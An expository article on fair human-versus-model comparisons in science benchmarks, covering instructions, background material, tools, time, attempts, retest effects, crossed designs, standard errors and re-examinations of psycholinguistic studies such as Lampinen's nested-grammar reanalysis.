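# Matching context between human experts and language models in tests of scientific reasoning

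## Human baselines and what counts as context

When companies and governments test language models on science questions, they often report a human baseline, which is the score that human scientists reached on the same questions. The scientists and the model have often worked with different instructions, reading material, tools and time, so part of the gap between their scores may come from those conditions rather than from a difference in ability.

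*Evaluating Claude's bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026) presents a set of 99 bioinformatics problems from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. One problem provides RNA-seq data, which record how active each gene was in a set of samples. Some samples are ordinary controls, and in the others the experimenters had knocked out (disabled) one gene, which the test-taker must identify. Claude and a panel of biologists both faced questions like this one, and Anthropic describes what each had to work with as follows.

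| | Claude | The biologists |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The question and its dataset | The question and its dataset |
| Software | An isolated workspace with standard bioinformatics tools, and permission to install more | Unreported |
| Databases | Public ones such as NCBI and Ensembl | Unreported |
| Time | Unreported | Unreported |
| Attempts | Five per question, averaged | Up to five experts per question, with one correct answer enough |
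| Knowledge brought along | Whatever training left behind | A career in the field |

Anthropic's only description of the biologists' working conditions is that they answered "from scratch". That could mean a week with a well-stocked workstation or an evening with a laptop, which would set different baselines. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI models, asks developers to describe what resources the human participants had. That information would fill most of the blanks in the right-hand column.

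### The basic terms

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems, vetted by people, for measuring some capability. The prompt is the text a model receives before it answers, including the question and any instructions, worked examples or documents the tester adds. A test is zero-shot if the prompt has no worked examples and few-shot if it has a few. It is closed-book if the test-taker can't use search or other outside sources.

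An agent is a language model that can act through tools over many steps, for example by running code, reading the output and then running more. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes agents by their behaviour, as systems that plan, adapt and act on their surroundings with little or no human oversight. *Messier* (2026), a collection of agent test runs, defines an agent as a model paired with a scaffold, the software that turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also counts the tools themselves as scaffolding. The definition in *Messier* is more useful for comparisons with people because it makes clear that a score measures the model and scaffold together. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of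 December 2025 that in late 2024 the best outside scaffolds raised average success on a software benchmark by almost 40% over the best model with a minimal scaffold.

Baseliners are the people researchers recruit to produce a human baseline. Researchers must then combine their results into one number, which they can do in more than one way. For the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI had 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience find errors that question writers had planted in published lab protocols. The median expert scored 42% and the experts' consensus scored 54%. Every model in that comparison scored below both figures, but a score of 48% would have been above the median expert's and below the consensus.

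AI companies want such comparisons to learn whether a model is good enough for professional work, which Anthropic gives as the purpose of its own benchmark. Governments also use them to assess security risks. Biologists with PhDs averaged 38% on the UK AI Security Institute's open-ended biology questions. Models first passed that score in early 2024 and were up to 60% above it by 2025. The institute takes this as one sign that the barriers limiting risky research to trained specialists are weakening. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), the government uses such findings in making policy and in its dealings with AI companies and national security partners.

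Working scientists care because reliable forecasts could make research cheaper. Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *SciPredict*, a benchmark for predicting experimental results, give the example of protein crystallization, where choosing the wrong conditions can waste months. A reliable forecast would let a laboratory drop weak experiments before paying for them, and it would replace an expert's own guess. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* that all these readers need a human baseline to make sense of a model's score. They reviewed 115 existing baselines and judged current methods too weak and too poorly documented to measure the difference between humans and models well.

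### The five components of context

Context is everything available to a test-taker besides its own ability. It has five components: instructions and examples, background material, tools and search, time and number of attempts, and prior familiarity with the task. A comparison matches context to the extent that these components are the same for people and models. Full matching is difficult because each component takes a different form for people than for models.

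A volunteer in a laboratory knows that it is an experiment, presumably wants to answer correctly, and can usually ask what a question means. A model has only the prompt. In *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?* (2024), Lampinen points out that a model trained to continue internet text may, without guidance, continue it in the style of a hurried, ungrammatical forum comment. He re-examined a comparison in which people had received instructions and training while the models were tested zero-shot, and he treats the prompt as the counterpart of what an experimenter tells a participant. A general-purpose model needs this orientation, unlike a narrow model built to imitate one mental process. Developers now give most models further training in following instructions, which reduces the problem, but the models still need to be given the conventions of a particular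 test.

Background material is whatever relevant information comes with the question, such as a paper or a summary of earlier findings. A biologist reads it slowly and selectively, while a model processes the whole text within seconds but may then rely on the wrong part. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), a biology benchmark of more than 1,900 tasks, tested models on questions about figures and tables with the image alone, with the entire paper, and with neither, so that the model had to find the paper itself. Scores dropped at each step. Repeated testing also affects people and models differently. In *SciPredict*, the human baseliners answered questions without background and then, in another round, with it. A person who sees a question again remembers the earlier answer, whereas a model can start each run with no memory of previous ones.

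A biologist who is allowed tools has a browser, a screen, sequence-editing software they have learned to use, and perhaps a colleague to ask. A model can use only the tools its scaffold exposes. When Laurent and colleagues gave models web search and code execution, scores rose substantially on finding papers and on handling DNA sequences, where one wrong letter makes an answer wrong. People make the same mistakes with sequences, which is why scientists built special software for them. Comparing a model without tools to a biologist with a sequence editor would therefore largely measure the effect of the editor.

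The rules on outside help differ as well. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of biological skills relevant to biosecurity, barred its baseliners from using AI and enforced the ban by using screenshots and checking submissions against model answers. OpenAI let models browse the web during a virology test but blocked a list of websites and manually reviewed runs that an automatic filter flagged for cheating.

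Time is also hard to equate. The *ABC-Bench* biologists had at most five hours per task and earned $200 for each one they finished, while every model ran every task ten times. A model may finish in minutes, so its practical limit is more often a compute budget or a cap on the number of steps. Models also don't tire, as *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (2022) notes, so researchers can repeat trials without fatigue lowering the results. Many publications don't report how much time the human participants had. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 benchmark reports for models that answer questions about images. Of these, 49 had a human baseline, and only one of those 49 stated a time limit.

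The way researchers count attempts can decide whether humans or models score higher. Anthropic's panel solved 76 of the 99 BioMysteryBench questions, or 77%, but a question counted as solved if any of up to five experts got it right. For the model, Anthropic averaged five attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model in the comparison, scored 82.6% on those 76 questions and 29.6% on the other 23, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new benchmark claims Claude can match human experts in bioinformatics*. Its overall score was therefore about 70%, somewhat below the pooled panel's. A single expert might well score lower than a single model attempt, but Anthropic reports no average for individual experts. Anthropic also states that Claude outperforms panels of five on some of the hardest questions, but the 23 questions are by definition the ones the panel missed, so any correct answer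 puts the model ahead. The Decoder adds that a larger or differently composed panel might have solved some of them.

Prior familiarity is the hardest component to specify. A biologist learns a narrow field in depth through a curriculum, teachers and years of lab work, while a model is trained on an enormous quantity of text up to some cutoff date and does no lab work. A closed-book model cannot look up that text. It retains only numerical parameters, from which it may reproduce a fact exactly, roughly or wrongly. Anthropic describes questions that Claude Opus 4.6 answered partly from knowledge acquired in training, where an expert would have had to combine several databases, and one question on which such knowledge misled it.

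General knowledge of biology surely counts as ability, while having already seen the question or its source paper counts as context. Evaluators can ask a biologist whether they have read the paper, but a model acquires both kinds of knowledge through the same training, so they are hard to tell apart. To address this, Sehwag and colleagues used only papers published after March 31, 2025, later than the training cutoffs of the models they considered. This safeguard stops working as developers release models with later cutoffs. It also doesn't cover human baseliners, who may have recently read the paper if they work in its subfield.

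### Performance and competence

Context matters because a score is only indirect evidence of ability. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) borrows a distinction from linguistics and developmental psychology between competence, the internal knowledge and states that explain a capacity, and performance, what a system does when prompted to use that knowledge. A native English speaker who blurts out "swimmed" still knows how to conjugate the verb. Limits on memory, attention or means of response, which Firestone calls performance constraints, can lower a score even when the competence is intact.

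His clearest example concerns infants. Babies drop their favourite toys, which could mean either that they do not know unsupported objects fall or that they have poor control of their hands. Psychologists therefore designed a test that required no hand control, a puppet show in which objects either rested on a surface or floated in mid-air. The infants stared measurably longer at the floating objects, as if surprised, so toy-dropping had been a poor test of what they knew about gravity.

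Machines also face constraints. Older image-recognition programs had to pick from a fixed list of labels, and they confidently labelled certain patterns of visual noise "crossword puzzle". Many researchers took this as evidence that the programs processed images in a way wholly unlike people. But when Zhou and Firestone put people under the same restriction, their choices agreed with the machine's more often than chance would predict. A model in the science tests is similarly constrained when it chooses the right operation on a long DNA sequence but miscopies a letter.

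Firestone proposes three ways to make a comparison fairer: place human limits on the machine, place machine limits on people, or give each a different task that plays the same role. The last is standard practice in psychology. Researchers who study reward give adults money, children stickers and rodents water, because using money for all three would keep the procedure identical but would not reward the rodents. By the same reasoning, giving a biologist and a model identical instructions does not guarantee that both understand the task equally well.

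If a critic can blame every failure on some constraint, no failure can be evidence that a model lacks an ability. Firestone proposes treating the constraint as a hypothesis and testing it by removing the constraint. Chimpanzees lack the vocal tract for English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with sign language. He still did not acquire its grammar, which strengthened the case for a real difference in competence. Likewise, people can learn one visual problem, judging whether two shapes are the same, from six examples, but the best image network of its type stayed near chance after a million. A score can also overstate a model's reasoning if the model is repeating an answer it met in training.

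Firestone worked mostly with image classifiers, and he mainly wanted to know whether machines resemble human minds. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, call this resemblance human-likeness, which shows in similar errors and doubts, and distinguish it from human-level performance, which means accuracy. Science benchmarks nearly always measure accuracy, but Firestone's argument still applies to them whenever someone infers from a score what the test-taker can do.

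### What a comparison is for

Which components to match depends on the question behind the comparison. If the question is who reasons better from the same information, Claude and the biologist studying the knocked-out gene would need the same data, software and databases, adequate time for each, and the same rule for counting attempts. They would still differ in prior familiarity, which evaluators should reduce where possible and otherwise declare.

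A laboratory head deciding how to staff a project wants to know whether a biologist or an AI agent does the job better in practice. For this comparison, each side should have what it would have at work. The biologist should have their own software and colleagues, and quite possibly an AI model, and the agent should run in the scaffold the laboratory would use. Removing the model's speed at reading, or the biologist's access to a colleague, would make the comparison worse. The two questions can have different answers. The results of Laurent and colleagues suggest that a model that interprets a figure well when a tester puts it in the prompt may do poorly at the whole job if it cannot find the paper.

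Some designs fall between the two. In *ABC-Bench*, for example, biologists worked alone, without AI, for up to five hours. This is a sensible baseline for judging how far a model could stand in for a specialist's unaided skill, but a less natural one for how biologists work when AI is available. Banning AI help also does not by itself put people and models on equal terms in a test of reasoning.

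## How unequal context changes the measured gap

A test score depends on who answers and on the context they answer in. Write S(model, M) for a model's score in context M, the one its testers gave it, and S(human, H) for the experts' score in context H, the one they worked in. The gap that a paper reports is the difference:

reported gap = S(model, M) − S(human, H)

Both the test-taker and the context change between those two scores. Separating their effects takes a third score, such as what the model would get in the experts' context, S(model, H). Adding and subtracting that score splits the gap in two:

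reported gap = [S(model, H) − S(human, H)] + [S(model, M) − S(model, H)]

The first bracket is the gap at equal context. The second is what the model gains from having its own context instead of the experts'. But the experts' context has no special claim to be the common one. If the model's context takes that role, the split becomes:

reported gap = [S(model, M) − S(human, M)] + [S(human, M) − S(human, H)]

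The second bracket is now what the experts would have gained from the model's context. In both versions the brackets sum exactly to the measured gap, but the two can give different results for who is ahead at equal context.

### An invented example

Suppose experts and a model answer the same questions about experimental results, with and without background knowledge. All the scores here are invented.

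| | Without background | With background | Gain from background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 20% | 30% | +10 points |
| Model | 24% | 27% | +3 points |
| Model's lead | +4 points | −3 points | −7 points |

A paper that gave the background only to the model would compare 27% with 20% and report a 7-point lead for the model. Whether the model is ahead at equal context depends on which context both receive. If neither has the background, the model leads by 4 points (24% to 20%), and the other 3 points of the reported lead come from giving it the background. If both have the background, the model trails by 3 points (27% to 30%), and the paper reports a lead only because the experts missed a 10-point gain.

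The two versions give different splits because background helps the experts more than it helps the model. Statisticians call this an interaction. Here it equals the model's gain minus the experts' gain, 3 − 10 = −7 points. The reported lead is the same size only by coincidence. If the interaction were zero, both versions would give the same split.

*Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) recounts how social scientists dealt with this problem. In 1955 the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa split the difference between two groups' death rates into a part due to their composition, such as age, and a part due to different death rates among similar people. In 1973 Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder independently published similar methods for wage gaps. Analysts typically pick one group as the reference, but Kitagawa averaged the two. In the invented example, averaging gives the model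 a lead of 0.5 points at equal context, plus a context effect of 6.5. Averaging avoids an arbitrary choice of reference, but the half-point lead doesn't describe any situation in which someone would actually work. Kitagawa also had a version that reports the interaction separately, which here gives 4 + 10 − 7.

Reporting all four scores is more useful than any of these splits because readers can find the comparison that fits their own case. For a laboratory where everyone will have the background, the relevant figure is −3.

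### The crossed design

A crossed design tests people and models both with and without the same piece of context, which gives all four scores. The questions, the wording of the context and the scoring rules stay fixed. Sehwag and colleagues used this design for background knowledge in SciPredict.

Evaluators who already have a mismatched comparison can often get a third score with little extra work by rerunning the model in the experts' context. In the example, this would show the 4 + 3 split without any new experts, but not the 10 points the experts stood to gain, which would take more expert time to measure. Rerunning the model also requires knowing the experts' context, and the *HumanVQA* audit found that papers rarely state even a time limit.

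In one medical study, letting doctors use search engines and medical references cut a language model's lead over them from 25.5 to 14.7 percentage points. McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models*, gave 302 difficult published cases to 20 doctors and to a medical version of PaLM 2, a Google model of the time. An answer counted as correct if a list of up to ten diagnoses included the right one. The model was correct in 59.1% of cases, compared with 33.6% for unaided doctors and 44.4% for doctors using search and references. The study did not test the model with search. The doctors also saw scans and tables of laboratory results, which the text-only model could not process, so even the unaided comparison did not have equal context.

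### When the same person answers twice

Those doctors answered each case unaided and then again with search, so some of their improvement may have come from seeing the case a second time. Psychologists call this the retest effect or practice effect. According to *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation*, a review of test construction, the average gain is 0.37 to 0.42 standard deviations when people repeat identical questions and 0.22 to 0.23 when they take an alternate version of the test. Shorter intervals between tests produce larger gains. Earlier studies cited in *Correction for retest effects across repeated measures of cognitive functioning* found the largest gain between the first test and the second, which are the two compared when people answer first without help and then with it.

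These figures come from tests of cognitive ability, and the effect may well be smaller for predicting experiments, where there is less technique to learn. Even so, a modest effect could change the result of the invented example. Suppose the experts' individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and the retest effect is 0.4 standard deviations, or 4 points. Background then accounts for only 6 of the 10 points the experts gained. With background but without the practice, they would score 26%, and the model would be 1 point ahead instead of 3 points behind.

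The bias can also go the other way. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology trainees reassessed mammograms with AI help while looking at their earlier answers. The study describes the result as anchored reassessment, since people may stick to their first answer. An expert who has already made a prediction and written out the reasoning may likewise give new background too little weight.

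Medical researchers face similar problems in crossover trials, in which each patient receives two treatments in turn. They assign the order at random, and many leave a "washout" period for the first treatment to wear off. Li, Yu and colleagues (2015) warn in *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis* that this design is unsuitable when the first treatment changes the patient permanently, as a vaccine does. Background knowledge is similar, because an expert who has read it can no longer answer the same question without it. Reversing the order for half the experts therefore does not help.

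A long break only partly solves the problem. The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), its guidance on testing software that marks possible abnormalities in scans, recommends at least four weeks between readings of the same cases. A radiologist may forget one scan among hundreds in that time, but a chemist is less likely to forget an explanation of why a reaction fails.

One remedy is to assign experts at random to answer with or without background, so that nobody sees a question twice. One group may still happen to contain stronger experts. Evaluators can reduce this problem by having both groups answer every question, giving one group background on half the questions and the other group background on the rest. *Assistive AI in Lung Cancer Screening* describes a first round of this kind, in which each radiologist read half the cases with AI and half without. The radiologists swapped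 halves a month later, a step that a study of background knowledge should leave out. Questions from the same paper should stay in the same half, because the background for one may give away the answer to another.

Another remedy is a control group that gets a second try with no new material. *The Impact of Situational Test Anxiety on Retest Effects* describes how researchers who evaluate training programmes use such groups to measure the gain from repetition alone. If the control group rises from 20% to 24% while the group given background rises from 20% to 30%, the estimated effect of background is 6 percentage points. The controls need the same delay and time to reconsider, or the subtraction removes too little of the gain from repetition.

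McDuff and colleagues had no such group, but they randomly assigned doctors to use either search or the model's help on their second try. Doctors with the model's help reached 51.7%, compared with 44.4% for those with search. Both groups answered twice, so this 7.3-point difference is much less susceptible to the retest effect than either group's improvement over its unaided answers. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) describes a trial with the same structure, in which physicians first answered unaided, then reassessed the cases with either the internet alone or the internet and a model.

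Models need none of these precautions if testers start a new session for each run.

### How precise the four scores are

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger pool. The standard error measures how much a score would typically vary from one draw to another. For a proportion correct p on n questions, with one answer to each, it is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. On 400 questions, the standard error is 2.1 percentage points for the model's score of 24% and 2.0 points for the experts' 20%. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 2.9 points. The 95% confidence interval for the model's 4-point lead runs from about −1.7 to 9.7 points, so the lead could easily be due to chance.

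That calculation doesn't account for both sides answering the same questions. A paired analysis subtracts the experts' score from the model's on each question, then calculates the average and spread of those differences. Questions that are hard for experts tend to be hard for models, and pairing removes this shared variation. If the correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.5, a value Miller uses for illustration, the standard error falls to 2.1 points and the interval narrows to about −0.1 to 8.1.

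The interaction is harder to measure because it combines the noise from all four scores. Without pairing, the −7-point estimate would have a standard error of 4.3 points and a confidence interval that includes zero. The paired version subtracts the experts' gain from the model's gain on each question, then averages the differences.

Clustering widens the intervals again. If ten experts answer 40 questions each, the simple formula treats their 400 answers as independent. But some experts are stronger than others, so answers from the same person are correlated, and the 400 answers contain less information than 400 independent ones would. Clustered standard errors account for this correlation. Miller applies them to questions that come in groups, such as several about one passage, and on one reading test the clustered standard error was three times the simple one. For the ten experts, a correlation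 of just 0.05 between answers from the same person would raise the standard error of their score from 2.0 to about 3.4 points. The FDA recommends confidence intervals that cover variation among both readers and cases, and a human baseline similarly needs intervals that cover variation among both experts and questions.

Researchers often skip these steps. Of the 83 crossover trials that Li and colleagues reviewed, only 19 reported a margin of error that accounted for the pairing. For language models, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small.

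In most comparisons, the experts' score adds far more uncertainty to the measured gap than the model's score does. If the experts' score has a standard error of 5 points and the model's has a standard error of 1 point, the unpaired difference has a standard error of 5.1 points. Measuring the model's score perfectly would reduce that only to 5.0.

The same conclusion follows from Miller's formula for the smallest difference that a test can reliably detect. In his example, two models answer 198 questions. With one answer per question from each model, the smallest detectable difference is 13.2 points, and with ten it is 7.5. If one side gives ten answers per question and the other gives only one, as when a single expert answers each question, the formula gives 10.8.

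Adding questions does not solve this either. If experts' abilities vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, testing ten of them gives an estimate of the average expert's score with a standard error of about 3 points, however many questions they answer. That is as large as the leads in the invented example. Halving it takes four times as many experts, which few projects can afford. A paper needs to include this uncertainty if it makes a claim about experts in general, but not if its claim is only about those ten people.

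### Floors and ceilings

Context can matter without changing the score. If the questions are so hard that experts get 2% right with or without background, the background looks useless. If a model already gets 98% without it, there is almost no room for a gain. Psychologists call these floor and ceiling effects. *Measuring forgetting*, a review of memory studies, adds that they make the measured variation too small. In a comparison of experts and models, that could make a misleading result look precise. The floor is higher on multiple-choice tests, since guessing among four options gets 25% right on average.

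Percentage scores are compressed well before they reach 0% or 100%. Suppose background multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 1.7 for everyone. An expert at 20% rises to 30%, while a model at 90% rises only to 94%. This produces an interaction of about −6 percentage points, even though there is no interaction in odds. *Illustrations of interactions needed when investigating sleep* therefore advises caution with interactions in proportion correct unless the lines cross, meaning that each side leads in one condition. They do cross in the invented example, where the model leads without background and trails with it, and no change of scale that preserves the order of scores can undo that. Evaluators can avoid much of the problem by running a pilot and choosing questions that both sides get right only some of the time.

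### What the design cannot separate

A crossed design isolates only the component it varies. If the experts who receive background also get an extra hour to read it, their gain reflects both the background and the hour. Crossing all five components of context, each present or absent, would take 32 conditions for the experts and another 32 for the model. Even with one component, the design measures the effect of supplying material, whether or not anyone uses it, so an expert who skims the background counts the same as one who studies it.

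Comparing scores with and without background also can't show whether a model has seen the test before. A model that memorized some of the answers in training would score higher in both conditions. Its measured gain from background might look normal, but its lead over experts given the same context would be too large, with or without background.

Participants tested without the background may already know the facts in it. A model may have learned them in training, and a specialist may have known them for years. In the invented example, the model's 3-point gain could mean that it already knew most of the background or that the facts were new to it and it failed to apply them, since the four scores would be the same either way.

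## Instructions, practice and prior familiarity

A human baseliner has usually read instructions, seen an example or two and perhaps practised with feedback before the first scored question. Some baseliners also have years of experience with the system the questions are about. The clearest experiments on instructions and practice come from language research, and the best measurement of familiarity with a project comes from software research.

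### Forty practice trials against none

Lampinen re-examined two studies by Yair Lakretz and colleagues on sentences with one clause nested inside another, such as "The actors that the boy behind the daughters interrupts are famous." The inner verb, "interrupts", has to agree with the singular noun "boy", which comes between two plural nouns. This pattern was the hardest for models.

The people in those studies began each session with 40 practice trials that covered every sentence type in a different vocabulary, and they learned after every trial whether they had answered correctly. The models were given only the beginning of each test sentence, with no examples or instructions. The models did worse than chance on the hardest pattern, and even the much larger GPT-3 did no better than chance. A reader could easily have concluded that such models cannot process nested grammar as people do.

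Lampinen gave the same test sentences to Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, and put two or eight correct example sentences before each one. A typical example was "The computer that the children build is fancy." The examples shared no nouns or verbs with the test sentences, and none had the hardest pattern. An answer counted as correct if Chinchilla assigned a higher probability to the right form of the verb than to the wrong one, so random guessing would be wrong half the time.

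| Outer, inner and distracting noun | Chinchilla, no examples | Two examples | Eight examples | People, first encounter after practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plural, singular, plural | 92% | 19% | 16% | 54% |
| Singular, singular, plural | 72% | 8% | 8% | 33% |
| Plural, singular, singular | 41% | 6% | 6% | 62% |
| Plural, plural, plural | 0% | 0% | 0% | 11% |

The error rates here are for the inner verb. With two examples, Chinchilla made fewer errors than people did on every sentence type, counting people's answers over the whole experiment. A model a tenth of its size also did better than people, with 25% errors on the hardest pattern after two examples and 22% after eight. When Lampinen nested the sentences one level deeper, Chinchilla's error rate rose to 39%, still below the human rate on the shallower sentences.

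The last column comes from his reanalysis of the original human data and covers only the first time each person saw a given pattern after the practice block. On the hardest pattern, people were wrong about half the time. Only 55 people completed the experiment, so the 95% confidence interval for the 54% runs from roughly 41% to 67%. Errors on this pattern seemed to decline with repetition, but each person saw it only five times and the trend fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.063). The data therefore don't establish that people learned during the test, but they undercut the assumption that people could handle these sentences reliably from the start.

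Lampinen lists differences that his prompts did not remove. The people read Italian and the models read English, and the two languages mark verbs differently. The tasks also differed. People looked for grammatical violations and could wait until the end of the sentence to respond, whereas the model had to choose a verb immediately. This difference in task affects the table because the human figures come from sentences that contained a violation. Someone inclined to accept sentences would make many errors on these, while a model choosing between two verbs has no option to accept. To reach its score, the model may also have needed far more language experience than any person has.

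### Orienting a model or teaching it

Eight example sentences could show a model what kind of text to produce, or they could teach it the grammar that the test is meant to measure. Only the first is comparable to telling a participant what the experiment is about.

Lampinen tested this by replacing the nested examples with sentences that give each subject its verb before introducing the next subject, such as "The singers know that the violinist plays." With eight of these examples and no nested ones, Chinchilla still made far fewer errors on the hardest pattern than people did. Adding nested examples reduced errors a little further. Most of the benefit therefore came from including correct, fairly complex sentences in the prompt.

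He also offers a loose formula for why the examples mattered mainly on hard sentences:

log P(answer) ≈ Σ [L(answer | context) × L(context | prompt)] + bias + noise

The sum runs over the kinds of text that the model might be continuing, such as edited prose, a joke or a careless forum post. Each kind contributes more to the sum if the prompt points to it strongly and the answer is likely within it. The bias is a constant preference for one form of the verb. On an easy sentence, the sum favours the right verb strongly enough to outweigh the bias. On a hard one, it favours the right verb only slightly, so the bias can decide the answer. Good examples give more weight to edited prose, which helps the sum outweigh the bias again. Lampinen proposes this as a possible explanation but did not test it directly.

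Written instructions worked much less well. One prompt told Chinchilla that it was about to take part in a language comprehension study and should complete the sentences with correct grammar. This is close to what an experimenter would tell a person, but it barely changed the results. Another prompt, which presented the sentences as examples from the linguist Noam Chomsky, reduced errors on every pattern, but Chinchilla still did worse than chance on the hardest one.

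Lampinen compares testing a broadly trained model without context to shouting a question at a stranger in the street, who may well ignore it or make a joke. The comparison fits Chinchilla better than instruction-trained models, and adding two sentences to the prompt is unlikely to cut a current model's error rate from 92% to 19% on a science test. But a current model can still lose points because nobody told it how many decimal places to give or whether "no effect" was an acceptable answer, which baseliners will know after a few practice questions.

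### When people lose an advantage

Lampinen closed a gap between people and models by giving the model more context, while Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues (2025), in *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans*, did so by giving people less. They started from a study by Vittoria Dentella and colleagues, in which people answered 90% of questions about short statements correctly and beat every model. In one item, Mary kissed Alice and Cleo, and the question is, "In this context, was Mary kissed?" The expected answer is no.

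Goldberg and colleagues suspected that people had scored so well by looking back and forth between the statement and the question. They recruited 120 people online and showed half of them the statement and question on one page. The other half saw the question only after the statement had disappeared. Accuracy fell from 85.2% to 73.0% when people could not reread the statement. Falcon-180B-Chat, an open model, scored 76% and GPT-4 scored 81%, both higher than the people who could not reread.

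Which human score to use depends on how rereading changes the task. In the published version of the study, *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements*, Rakshit, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary comprehension is sequential and that people who scan a text for an answer are solving a puzzle instead. They acknowledge that a model has access to the whole text while it answers. In that respect, the condition without rereading is less equal, because people lose access to the text while the model keeps it. When both had the text available, people led GPT-4 by about 4 percentage points. The choice of condition no longer affects who is ahead with the newer models o1-mini and GPT-5, which beat people in both.

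For science benchmarks, the human score with rereading is the natural one to use, because scientists can reread a question while they work on it. The experiment is still useful for showing how much a small change in presentation can affect scores, since people scored 12 points higher when the statement stayed on the screen.

Some of the difficulty also came from a missing instruction. In 40% of the items, the question was about an action that people usually return, such as kissing or hugging. The answer key counted it as an error to infer that the action was returned, although nobody had told the participants to ignore such inferences. People and the weakest models made more errors on these items than on the others.

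Instructions can also determine which standard a test-taker applies. Rakshit and colleagues asked people to rate seven difficult sentences for grammaticality, and the participants' average rating disagreed with the answer key on six. GPT-4o gave similar ratings to the participants when asked only for a judgment. When told to respond as an expert in generative syntax, the theory behind the key, it agreed with the key on five of the seven. A tester who gives such a prompt only to the model tells it, but not the human participants, whose opinion counts as correct. Scientists from a neighbouring field might need that information too, though those tested in their own field may not.

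### Testing people without preparation

Evaluators could withhold preparation from people instead of preparing the model. Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023), in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, tried to make their participants "as zero-shot as possible". The underlying task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Each person answered a single test question, without feedback, and all the control questions came afterwards so that they could not serve as practice. The researchers collected 597 responses covering 194 questions and discarded 93 responses, mostly from people who had answered too fast to have read the text.

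That design would be very expensive with scientists because each expert could answer only one question. A 400-question benchmark would need 400 experts, instead of ten answering 40 questions each. Webson and colleagues call the condition highly controlled and perhaps contrived, because people in ordinary life and in most experiments get a chance to familiarise themselves with a task.

Even then, people behaved as if they had some context. Some saw an irrelevant remark in place of the instruction, such as a complaint about the inflections of Middle English. They had to answer yes or no without a stated question, yet 79% of their answers were correct for the task the researchers intended. The four models scored between 67% and 83% with the same remark. People and models apparently both answered the question a tester would be likely to ask about two sentences. They differed when the instruction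 was misleading, for example when it was to judge whether two sentences meant the same thing. People did as instructed, while most of the models tended to keep judging whether one sentence followed from the other. GPT-4 was closer to the human pattern, though inconsistent.

A pilot by the same team indicates how quickly people pick up a test's conventions. Undergraduates answered 32 questions in a row under one fixed instruction, and some of them learned after each answer whether it was right. One student, told to judge paraphrases, worked out from the feedback that the real task was different and switched to it. Another was told to judge grammar and got no feedback. Since nearly every sentence was grammatical, this student decided that "grammar" must also cover whether the statement was true. The pilot had only a handful of participants, and the researchers did not expand it, partly because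 of the cost.

The second student's experience matters for ordinary human baselines because a scientist who answers 40 questions in one sitting can learn how the test-writer thinks, even without being told any answers. A model that starts a new session for each question doesn't have that opportunity. Evaluators can check for this learning by giving each expert the questions in a different random order and comparing early answers with late ones, much as Lampinen isolated first encounters. They could also let the model see the earlier questions, though this would make its answers depend on one another.

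Webson and colleagues conclude that tests with examples are probably the better way to find out what a model can do, but they would not ignore results from tests without examples. A model that follows an instruction only after seeing examples has a weakness if its users won't supply any.

### Whether prompting is unfair help

Critics of these re-examinations object that they retest the model under better conditions but keep the original human score. The most detailed exchange concerns a study in which Dentella, Fritz Günther and Evelina Leivada asked people and models whether 80 English sentences were grammatical. The models did badly and tended to answer yes regardless of the sentence.

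In *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) pointed out that people in the original test had pressed one of two keys, while the models had written free answers for the researchers to interpret. They reran the test on the models with the exact prompt that people had seen. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 then scored higher than people, while two older models stayed near chance. In a separate analysis without the question, they paired each sentence with a near-identical one that differed in grammaticality and checked which one the model assigned a higher probability. Even the older models were nearly perfect on most constructions by this measure.

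Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, answered that the paired analysis is a different and easier task, since people had judged sentences one at a time. When Leivada and colleagues tried to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences by their individual probabilities, the best possible cut-off classified only 58% to 60% of them correctly, about the same as in their original study. They also found a lenient scoring decision in the rerun with the human prompt, where the model was supposed to reply C for correct or N for incorrect. Hu and colleagues had accepted the reply "I will be meeting with John and Karen C".

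The objection to the paired analysis is sound if the purpose is to compare scores. Choosing the better of two sentences can be much easier than judging one alone, and nobody gave people the paired version. The objection is weaker against the rerun, which made the conditions more alike by giving people and models the same question and the same two answers. Leivada and colleagues cite one oddly scored reply and don't report how many others there were, so the effect on the models' lead is unclear. *Language in vivo vs. in silico*, a later paper from the sceptical side, defends asking models direct questions on the grounds that researchers have run such experiments with people for decades.

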